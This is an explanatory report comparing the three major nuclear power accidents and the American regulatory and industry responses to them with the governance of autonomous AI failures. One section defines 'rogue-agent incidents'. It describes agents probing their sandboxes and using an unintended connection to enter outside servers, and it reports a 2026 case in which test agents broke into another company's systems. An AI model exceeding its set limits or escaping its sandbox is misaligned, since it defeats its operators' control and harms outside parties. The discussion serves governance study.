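# Nuclear power accidents as a precedent for responding to autonomous AI failures

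## Reactor accidents, AI agents and the question of precedent

Three accidents have changed how governments and companies run nuclear power stations more than any others: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The responses ranged from new conditions in reactor licences to international treaties, and some countries decided to abandon nuclear power. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) governance have begun to study these accidents and the responses to them for guidance, because AI companies also run systems that can fail in unintended ways and do damage outside the company.

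### How a reactor core overheats

The core of a reactor holds thousands of thin metal tubes filled with uranium fuel, usually standing in water. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. The heat does not stop with it. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these give off "decay heat" long after shutdown. A common approximation for a reactor that ran at power P₀ for T seconds, and shut down t seconds ago, is

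P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

For a large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, the formula gives about 190 megawatts one second after shutdown, 32 after an hour and 14 after a day. Fourteen megawatts can boil off about 22 tonnes of water an hour, so operators have to keep water moving through the core for days, and the pumps normally need electricity.

If the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the exposed tubes heat up quickly. Their zirconium alloy reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. The tubes burst and release radioactive gases, and eventually the fuel itself melts. A steel pressure vessel surrounds the core, and in most designs a containment surrounds the vessel. The containment is a gas-tight shell, often of thick concrete lined with steel, that holds in whatever escapes from the fuel. If it stays intact, a core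 can melt and do almost no harm outside the plant.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. It began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in the non-nuclear part of the Pennsylvania plant, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

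Cooling water was now escaping as steam without the staff knowing. No gauge measured the water level over the core, so the staff relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which looked high enough. They feared that this tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. Decay heat alone melted part of the core.

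The containment held, and the release was mostly xenon and krypton, gases that the body does not retain. The NRC puts the average extra dose to the roughly two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. It puts the largest possible dose at the site boundary at less than 100 millirem, about what a resident receives from natural sources in a year. Nobody ordered a general evacuation, but the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many others chose to go. Time's *Atomic-age pioneers start their lives again* puts the number who left at about 100,000 of the area's 650,000 residents.

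The best estimate of deaths from the Three Mile Island accident is zero, though investigators found short-lived mental distress, worst among people who lived close to the plant or had small children. Yet the NRC lists a dozen major changes that followed, including changes to operator training and the founding of an industry body that inspects its own members. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) offers part of the explanation by citing an industry saying, "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere", and notes that investment in nuclear power has fallen after accidents even where nobody died. A partial meltdown in one plant is evidence about all plants with similar equipment and staff training, and regulators and investors can act on that evidence without waiting for casualties.

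### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl accident was a runaway chain reaction, not a case of overheating after shutdown. On 26 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 were running an engineering test at low power with safety systems switched off. In the reactor's Soviet design, the cooling water absorbed neutrons, so the reaction sped up when water turned to steam. The control rods had graphite tips that could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods entered the core. Power surged, and steam explosions destroyed the reactor and tore open the building. The plant had no containment like the one that saved Three Mile Island, and the burning core lay open to the air.

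*Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a report by UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, describes a release from Chernobyl that lasted about ten days. The release rate was high on the first day, fell for five days, rose again and then dropped abruptly. In total, the reactor released about 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131, which decays within weeks, and 85 of caesium-137, which stays in the soil for decades. (A petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ radioactive decays per second.) Atmospheric weapons tests had released about eleven times as much caesium, but Chernobyl's came from a single building, and some of it fell on practically every country in the northern hemisphere. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 and moved more in later years.

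The death toll from Chernobyl depends on which deaths are counted. Two workers died in the immediate aftermath. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation syndrome in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, 28 of whom died from it. UNSCEAR counts more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents at the time, 15 of them fatal by 2005. Radioactive iodine in milk caused a substantial fraction of these cancers. In total, at most 45 deaths can be traced to particular people.

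Any death toll above that is a projection. The best-known figure, about 4,000, comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks this down into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer, and an estimated 3,940 cancer deaths, past and future, among some 586,000 recovery workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-hit districts. Even the count of 47 is uncertain, because it appears to include 19 survivors of radiation syndrome who died in later years, and UNSCEAR judges that those deaths were usually unrelated to radiation. The World Health Organization (WHO) projected up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths, as reported in UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, a figure that includes several million people with smaller doses. Estimates that add up doses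 across all of Europe run into the tens of thousands.

These figures differ mainly because of what they assume about small doses. Most projections use the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Suppose that five million people each receive 10 millisieverts, a few years' worth of natural background radiation. At the usual coefficient of about 5 per cent per sievert, the model yields 2,500 deaths. If doses that small do no harm, there would be none. UNSCEAR finds reasonable evidence of extra cancers after sudden doses above 100 millisieverts but nothing conclusive at much smaller ones, so it refuses to project a number for people with low doses. This does not mean that the number is zero, because even several thousand extra cancers would be undetectable among the millions that occur anyway.

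Some scientists think the official bodies have been too reassuring. Twenty years after the accident, Baverstock and Williams agreed that thyroid cancer had killed very few people, but argued that the focus on it had drawn attention away from other possible effects. A fair reading is that there will be a few dozen identifiable deaths and perhaps several thousand more, over many decades, that can never be distinguished from deaths with other causes.

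### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast of Honshu cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors that were running shut down automatically. The tsunami then flooded the emergency diesel generators, and without reliable power for cooling, decay heat severely damaged three of the six cores. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the reactor buildings, and the containments leaked. The origins of the accident went back much further. Verma and Williams note that the height of the seawall, the position of the generators and the design of the containment were all settled before construction began.

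Common estimates of Fukushima's release to the air are 100 to 500 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6 to 20 of caesium-137, well below Chernobyl for both. More than 150,000 people left their homes, some on official orders and some by choice. The earthquake and tsunami killed over 20,000 people, so distinguishing the harm caused by the reactors takes some care.

Little harm from the radiation itself has been detected. UNSCEAR's 2020 assessment of the Fukushima accident, which the UN Information Service (2021) summarised, found no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and the committee doubts that any future rise in cancer will be discernible. Doctors found many more thyroid cancers in children than expected, but UNSCEAR attributes this to highly sensitive ultrasound screening, which picks up abnormalities that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In 2018 Japan's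 government accepted one plant worker's death from lung cancer as work-related for compensation.

Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 deaths from the hardships that followed the disaster, including those of frail patients whose care broke down during the evacuation. The count does not separate people who fled radiation from people who lost their homes to the tsunami. Japan's Ministry of the Environment points out that UNSCEAR's assessment leaves out this sort of harm, along with distress, stigma and lost livelihoods. Although Fukushima's radiation killed almost nobody, the accident can still be said to have killed a great many people, and the response to it caused much of the harm.

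### Who governed nuclear safety before 1979

Before Three Mile Island, each country regulated the safety of its own reactors. A company or state body that wanted to build a reactor submitted the design to its government, which decided whether to license it, set conditions and sent inspectors. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975. In the Soviet Union, the state designed, built, ran and supervised the reactors.

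The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, had much less authority over safety, the prevention of accidents, than over safeguards, the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its authority over safeguards came largely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states without nuclear weapons had accepted inspection. Its safety standards were mostly advisory. It could insist on them in projects it assisted, but it could send experts to examine an ordinary power station only if the government invited them. No general treaty required a state to tell its neighbours about an accident until governments agreed to one in 1986, after Chernobyl.

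### AI agents and rogue-agent incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent repairing a program will run a command, process the output, choose the next command and continue, sometimes for hours. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with few or no connections to other machines, so that mistakes stay inside. A sandbox serves the same purpose as a reactor's containment building, but an agent can probe its sandbox for gaps, whereas the concrete shell and the steam inside it are passive.

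A rogue-agent incident is an event in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions outside the limits set for it. This excludes misuse, such as a criminal directing an agent to break into a bank. It also excludes cases where an agent follows a malicious command planted on a web page, because the instruction came from an attacker. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a folder it had permission to edit is excluded too, because it made the error within its limits. An event can meet the definition even if nobody was hurt, and applying the definition requires no theory of what the agent "wants".

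Cases are harder to classify when a sandbox isn't fully sealed. Suppose a developer means to isolate a test but mistakenly leaves an internet connection open, and the agent uses it to enter a stranger's server. This counts as a rogue-agent incident if the developer had confined the task to the test environment, because the limits are those the developer set, even if the software didn't enforce them. If the developer never made the limit clear, the case is closer to an ordinary failure of supervision.

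Such incidents occurred in 2026 at American frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best-known was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What the nuclear comparison can show

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most concern the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many deal with the Manhattan Project, deterrence, arms control or the idea of an "IAEA for AI"; work on domestic safety regulation, including the lessons of nuclear power, is relatively new. Hatz also collects serious objections to the analogy: inspectors cannot weigh software as they can uranium, private companies lead AI development whereas states led the early nuclear programmes, AI changes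 faster than institutions do, and governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI. That seems right, but it limits what the accidents can prove. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the valve at Three Mile Island had closed. Three accidents are enough to refute a claim that disasters always lead to a certain kind of rule, but too few to establish such a claim.

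The three accidents do allow two questions. One is which kinds of response follow which kinds of accident. The accidents differ in how many people they harmed, how far the fallout travelled and what sort of government had to answer for them, so one can ask whether regulators and voters reacted to the death toll, to contamination across borders or to something else, such as the discovery that experts had been wrong.

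The other question is whether an accident in one country has ever brought a technology under international control. Control here has the strict sense of the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international body command of the raw materials and a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear activities. It followed the use of a weapon in war, not an accident, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A treaty that requires a state to report an accident is far more modest, since the state keeps its reactors and still licenses them itself.

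## Three Mile Island and the tightening of American reactor licences

Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it. Its chairman was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other members included a state governor, a trade union leader, a sociologist, a nuclear engineer and a woman who lived near the plant. In *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) described the commission as one of the most diverse groups he had ever worked with.

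Carter created the commission by executive order, and it first met in late April 1979. It could not change a rule, suspend a licence or fine anyone, and only Congress could give it the power to compel testimony. Congress did so in May, and the commission's staff then took more than 150 depositions. The commission delivered its report on 30 October.

### Attitudes before hardware

The commission concluded that the plant's equipment was good enough that the stuck valve would have remained a minor incident if people had handled it properly. The four men in the control room had not been trained for this kind of failure, and their written procedures were confusing, so the commission did not put most of the blame on them.

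The industry had also ignored a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and staff had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send its customers clear instructions, but the company sent no new instructions.

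The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively, and it asked above all for a change of attitudes. It thought that years of operation without visible harm to the public had turned a belief that reactors were safe enough into a conviction. The NRC's reviewers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, where automatic systems have to act within seconds, and had paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and leave more to the operators.

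The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. His report of January 1980 similarly concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were problems of management, not equipment. Rogovin's team also calculated that much of the fuel would have melted if the operators had left the leak open for another 30 to 60 minutes, but about half the core had already melted. Nobody knew this until clean-up crews began lowering cameras into the vessel in 1982, so both inquiries underestimated the severity of the accident.

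The two reports also drew too sharp a contrast between people and hardware. The light that misled the operators showed whether the valve had received the electrical signal to close, not whether it had closed. This was a fault in the equipment and in the thinking of whoever designed the panel, and the changes that followed dealt with both.

### What Carter and the NRC turned down

The NRC had five commissioners, as it still does, who ran the agency and voted on its rules and major decisions. The Kemeny Commission thought this left nobody in charge. It proposed a new executive-branch agency headed by a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. Rogovin also wanted a single administrator.

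Replying on 7 December, Carter (1979) said in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that he agreed with "the letter and the spirit and the intent" of the recommendations. Yet he kept five commissioners and proposed a stronger chairman, who could choose key staff and act for all five in an emergency. Congress let that plan take effect in 1980. The argument for keeping five was that a president would find it harder to pressure members who served staggered terms and came from both parties.

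Several members of the Kemeny Commission wanted to stop new construction permits until the reforms were in place, but no version of this proposal got the seven votes it needed. Carter did not want a long halt because events in Iran had put oil supplies in doubt, and he estimated that one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day.

Some of the commission's smaller proposals also failed. It wanted regional stocks of potassium iodide, which fills the thyroid with harmless iodine so that it absorbs little of the radioactive kind. During the accident, federal officials had to have more than 200,000 bottles made in a hurry. The NRC declined for two decades to set binding rules on stocks for the public, and in 2001 it required only that states consider them. The commission also wanted new plants built as far from population centres as feasible, but the NRC never wrote a fixed population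 limit into its rules.

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that gives the NRC a second opinion on reactor safety, have the power to start rulemaking. The NRC adopted a weaker version, letting the panel recommend a rule and guaranteeing it a response within 90 days.

### From a pause to a list of conditions

The NRC stopped issuing licences after the accident while it worked out what to change. Carter had no authority to order or end this pause, because the NRC decides on licences independently. He endorsed the pause but urged the agency to finish its work within six months, by early June 1980.

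The NRC missed that date for full-power operation. In February 1980 it allowed the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee to load fuel and run at up to 5 per cent of full power. In August it gave North Anna 2 in Virginia the first full-power licence since the accident. The pause lasted about 11 months for testing and 17 for commercial operation.

Meanwhile, the NRC staff turned the inquiries' findings into a work programme. The *NRC Action Plan* (NUREG-0660), published in May 1980, combined work for the NRC itself with changes it might require of the plants. NUREG-0737, published that autumn, listed the items from the plan that the commissioners had approved, explained what would satisfy each one, and gave implementation dates.

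Neither document was a regulation, so the NRC had to make the items binding in other ways. A company with an unfinished reactor had to satisfy the relevant items before it got an operating licence. For reactors already in service, the NRC asked each owner to commit to the changes, then confirmed many of the commitments by formal order. A change that the regulator requires after granting a licence is called a backfit. The NRC later wrote some of the requirements into its general rules.

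### Control rooms, operators, inspectors and evacuation

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. After the accident, the NRC made reactor owners fit direct indicators of valve position and review their control rooms with specialists in how people read instruments. It also required a display that gathered the most important safety measurements in one place. Much of this work continued through the 1980s.

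The operators' procedures changed in a more basic way. Under the old ones, a crew had to diagnose which accident was happening and then follow the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led them to follow the wrong instructions. The new procedures were based on symptoms. When the cooling water came too close to boiling, for example, the crew had to restore cooling, whatever the cause. The NRC also required an adviser with engineering training on every shift.

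Before the accident, many crews trained on simulators that they shared with other plants. The Three Mile Island operators had used one belonging to Babcock & Wilcox, which had never programmed it to reproduce the conditions they would face in the accident. A 1987 rule gave plant owners until 1991 to provide simulators suited to their own plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, began accrediting training programmes.

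Resident inspectors are NRC staff who work full time at one plant and live nearby. The agency had begun to post them before the accident, but many sites had none. Carter told the agency to post them faster, and it now normally keeps at least two at each site. Residents can walk into the control room on an ordinary night, so they don't depend as heavily on the company's records as visiting inspectors do.

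Evacuation planning gave the NRC the most trouble, because the agency depended on governments it did not control. Local officials around Three Mile Island had evacuation plans for a five-mile radius, and during the accident they suddenly had to consider ten miles and then twenty. An August 1980 rule required plans to shelter or evacuate people within about ten miles of a plant and to protect food and water within about fifty. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judged the plans, and the plants, counties and states had to rehearse them.

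This arrangement gave local politicians considerable leverage over a federal licence. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant in time and refused to take part in planning. New York's governor backed the county. The NRC changed its rules so that it could assume officials would give some help in a real emergency, and it licensed Shoreham for full power in 1989. By then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never run commercially.

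### A water gauge, from requirement to installation

One of the new requirements concerned the water-level gauge that Three Mile Island had lacked. Boiling-water reactors already had one. Pressurised-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, normally keep the vessel completely full, so their designers had seen no need to measure the level.

In July 1979 an NRC task force asked for a meter that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling, and for proposals on a more direct measurement. NUREG-0737 then set 1 January 1982 as the date for installing the extra instruments. One of the two designs that became common used pairs of thermometers at different heights, with a small heater next to one thermometer in each pair. Water carries heat away much better than steam does, so a widening gap between the two readings shows that the water has dropped below that height.

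The other design measured the difference in pressure between the top and the bottom of the vessel. For still water of density ρ and height h, with g for the acceleration of gravity, this is

Δp = ρgh

Ten metres of water at operating temperature, with a density of about 700 kilograms per cubic metre, produces a pressure difference of 69 kilopascals. The system pressure is around 15,500 kilopascals, so the instrument has to measure a difference of less than half a per cent of the total. It also has to allow for the pressure difference the pumps add and for changes in the water's density as it heats up.

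Some owners argued that their existing instruments were enough, and that a new gauge could fail in an accident and mislead operators again. The deadline passed, and in December 1982 the NRC told most owners of pressurised-water reactors to install a system and agree a schedule. Many did not finish until the mid-1980s.

The hardware, cabling and engineering cost perhaps a few million dollars per reactor, but shutting a plant just for the installation could have cost more. If replacement electricity costs an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $720,000 each day it is shut. Owners therefore preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown, which came only every year or so. Such waits, repeated across dozens of requirements, explain much of the delay in the action plan without assuming bad faith by the owners.

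### Limits on the power to order backfits

Plant owners complained that NRC staff were asking for changes faster than engineers could judge which were worth making. The agency had had a backfit rule since 1970 but seldom applied it formally. In 1981 it set up an internal committee to screen demands that would affect many plants, and in 1985 it adopted a much stricter backfit rule.

Under that rule, the staff had to show that a backfit would increase safety substantially and that the gain justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, sued the NRC, arguing that the law does not let the agency weigh cost against the basic level of safety, known as "adequate protection". A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1987 because it was unclear on this point. The NRC reissued it in 1988, and the courts upheld the new version, which explicitly lets the agency order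 a change without weighing costs if a plant violates its licence or if adequate protection requires the change.

For anything beyond adequate protection, much depends on how the NRC values radiation that people would avoid. It measures this in person-rem: one person-rem is a dose of 1 rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose that a $5 million modification reduces the yearly chance of a large release by 1 in 100,000 for 30 years, and that such a release would give the population five million person-rem. The expected saving is

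5,000,000 × 0.00001 × 30 = 1,500 person-rem

The NRC valued each person-rem averted at $1,000 in the 1980s. At that value the benefit is $1.5 million, and the modification fails the cost-benefit test if only radiation dose is counted. At $5,200, the value the agency adopted in 2022, the benefit is $7.8 million and the modification passes. The NRC also counts property damage and other effects, and the commissioners use judgement as well as arithmetic.

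The backfit rule protects owners against expensive changes that do little good, but it makes safety improvements depend on estimates of very small probabilities, about which engineers know least. It also encouraged bargaining. In 1989 the NRC asked owners of an older General Electric design to install stronger vents for relieving pressure in the containment. It planned formal backfit analyses for those who declined, and most owners volunteered to install the vents.

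### Did the accident end American reactor building?

After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities in the United States finished more than 40 reactors that were already under way, raising the number in service from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The claim that the accident ended reactor building is therefore false if taken literally, but the claim that it ended new orders is more serious.

Orders for American reactors had also fallen sharply before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than 30 in 1974, and 13 over the next four years, including only two in 1978. They never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Roughly two-fifths of all cancellations also came before the accident. Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2013 that the industry's decline was well under way by then.

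The main reason was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts that planned for growth of 7 per cent a year would expect to need about 19,700 megawatts a decade later. If demand grew by only 2.5 per cent a year, it would need 12,800 megawatts, a difference equal to the output of about seven large reactors. High interest rates made plants that took ten years to build even less attractive.

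A count of cancellations does not show how far each project had progressed. Many of the early cancellations involved reactors that existed mostly on paper, while several later ones involved plants on which utilities had spent billions. Midland in Michigan and Zimmer in Ohio were far advanced when their owners gave up on them as nuclear projects in 1984. The figures also cannot show whether orders would have recovered in the 1980s without the accident.

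In a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus studied the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" cost, which excludes interest by treating a plant as if it were built in a single night. American costs were already rising in the early 1970s, but reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost far more, and the most expensive came to more than $10,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Costs fell in South Korea, which the researchers took as evidence that nuclear power need not become more expensive.

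Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that overnight cost, which excludes interest, leaves out a large part of what utilities pay, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. The first objection matters a good deal because delays add interest. If a company spends $3 billion evenly over six years and pays 10 per cent interest, the plant costs about $4.1 billion when it opens. If the same spending is spread over twelve years, the cost is $5.8 billion. If the accident's main effect was delay, overnight cost understates that effect, though the high interest rates of those years had other causes.

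In a 2020 article in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed why the cost of a standard American plant roughly doubled between 1976 and 1987. Indirect expenses such as engineering and site supervision accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. This is consistent with builders redoing designs as requirements changed, but also with poor management. Comparing 1976 with 1987 also cannot show whether the trend changed in 1979, and costs had already been rising for years by then. The energy economist Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the real cost of newly completed reactors more than doubled between 1971 and 1978.

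The accident probably made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete, and it gave utilities another reason not to order new ones. It did not cause the collapse in orders, which happened before the accident. The United States never made a national decision to stop building reactors, whereas Sweden held a national referendum on the future of its reactors in 1980.

### The rules under revision

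Since 2024, Congress and the White House have pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. That year's ADVANCE Act cut licensing fees for advanced reactor developers and offered prizes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) notes. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

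President Donald Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He gave the NRC 9 months to propose revised rules and 18 months to finalise them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. He also ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The goal is 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

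Trump justified the order by contrasting the 133 reactors authorised for construction between 1954 and 1978 with only two that have entered service since. The figure of two is correct only if it excludes reactors authorised before 1979, since dozens of those started up in the 1980s. Utilities had also almost stopped ordering reactors by 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Slow licensing may well have deterred later projects, but these numbers do not show that it caused the drop.

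The eighteen months ended on 23 November 2026. A December 2025 timetable published by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had several final rules due in the last few days before that date, but the work ran late. Eight proposed rules had their comment periods in July and August 2026, according to the Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue well into 2027 (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

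The NRC had issued several final rules by late November. In March it completed Part 53, a licensing framework open to many reactor types, which Congress had asked for in 2019. In April it relaxed the procedure for mandatory licensing hearings. In October it finalised a rule that lets developers support a commercial application with data from reactors tested for the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics fear this could bypass civilian oversight, and that the NRC says it will still review every application independently. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

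Two weeks later the NRC moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that takes away the committee's right to recommend new rules and receive a response within 90 days. That right survived, in weakened form, from the Kemeny Commission's proposal. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by mid-December.

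Other proposals would affect more of the regulatory system that developed after 1979. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July that covers emergency preparedness among many other subjects. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal that includes more flexible licensing of control-room staff and a new procedure for imposing requirements on existing plants, which the backfit rule covers. How far these changes loosen the older protections will depend on the final wording.

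Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, but the agency found too little scientific support to declare a safe threshold, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It does propose to drop the requirement that doses already under the legal limit be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". In WYSO's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the health physicist Emily Caffrey objects that nobody agrees on what is reasonable, while Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that companies would lose their incentive to protect people beyond what the limits require.

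The dispute over who controls the NRC has also returned. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence, partly because it must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this in Murphy's Reuters report, saying that the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions. Kemeny had wanted the regulator to answer more directly to the president so that somebody would be responsible for safety, but a president who mainly wants faster approvals can use the same authority.

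The agency also has fewer experienced people to do the work. According to FedScoop, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

Three Mile Island is itself one of the plants in line for a restart. Unit 1, next to the reactor that melted, was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and took no damage, but the NRC kept it closed until 1985. It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Constellation, the present owner, plans to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* gave 2028 as the target in May 2025, and a month later Constellation moved the date up to 2027. Palisades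 in Michigan was the first reactor in decommissioning that the NRC allowed to restart, so Unit 1 will be among the first to go through that review.

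## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and inspection by competitors

Before 1979, American utilities had no organised way to learn from one another's mistakes, and the crew at Three Mile Island had learned nothing from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and they have used it to inspect one another's plants ever since. In these peer reviews, experts from other operators examine a plant and report their findings, but they cannot fine the owner or close the plant.

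INPO's founders acted largely out of self-interest. The NRC's pause in licensing had held up companies with no connection to Three Mile Island, and after another accident all of them could have lost their licences and their remaining public support. According to an NRC transcript, INPO's board later told the commissioners that many in the industry had seen by April and May 1979 that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the companies incorporated INPO before the Kemeny Commission reported. They formally established it in December. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after the utilities' shared risk, and judged the resulting self-regulation a surprising success.

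The commentator Jack Devanney puts more weight on insurance as a motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner had to contribute if an accident anywhere caused more damage than ordinary insurance would cover, so the utilities in effect insured one another. But in 1979 the law capped that contribution at $5 million per reactor. A plant was worth hundreds of millions, so the threat to licences was probably the stronger motive.

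### One inspection, from the visit to the insurance premium

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, made up of INPO staff, reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities, an executive adviser from the industry, and someone from the host company. INPO had about 360 staff at the time, some on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 it borrowed more than 600 other people for short assignments. Inspections also train the visiting specialists, who take what they learn back to their own utilities.

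The team usually spends about two weeks at the plant. It looks at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and watches control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. It also tries to judge the plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety ahead of other goals. Evaluators compare what they see with written "performance objectives", which describe excellent practice and often go beyond NRC rules.

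The 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how this works for a single objective, which required managers to monitor station activities. The evaluator found that managers were not involved enough in day-to-day supervision, pointed to problems in areas such as maintenance and housekeeping, and recommended that managers watch the work in person more often. Notes from the evaluation are among papers that John Austin (1988), president of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC.

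At a final meeting, the team tells the utility's chief executive the plant's rating on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The utility answers each finding with a plan to correct it, and the next team checks whether the correction worked.

INPO and its members keep the reports confidential. Plant staff are likely to speak more freely if their remarks will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and members avoid using INPO documents in court. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read the reports on site. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold some other INPO safety reports from a campaign group, partly because the industry might otherwise have stopped supplying them. Ratings sometimes become public, as when the IBEW, the electrical workers' union, announced that Arkansas Nuclear One had risen to a 1 from a reported 3 two years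 earlier. But people who live near a plant normally cannot find out that INPO thinks it is badly run.

INPO's 2007 report mentions only the private disclosure of ratings at the final meeting, but Rees describes an annual closed gathering at which INPO's president showed all the chief executives the latest ratings for each company. A poor rating shown to their peers would have been harder for executives to ignore than a critical letter.

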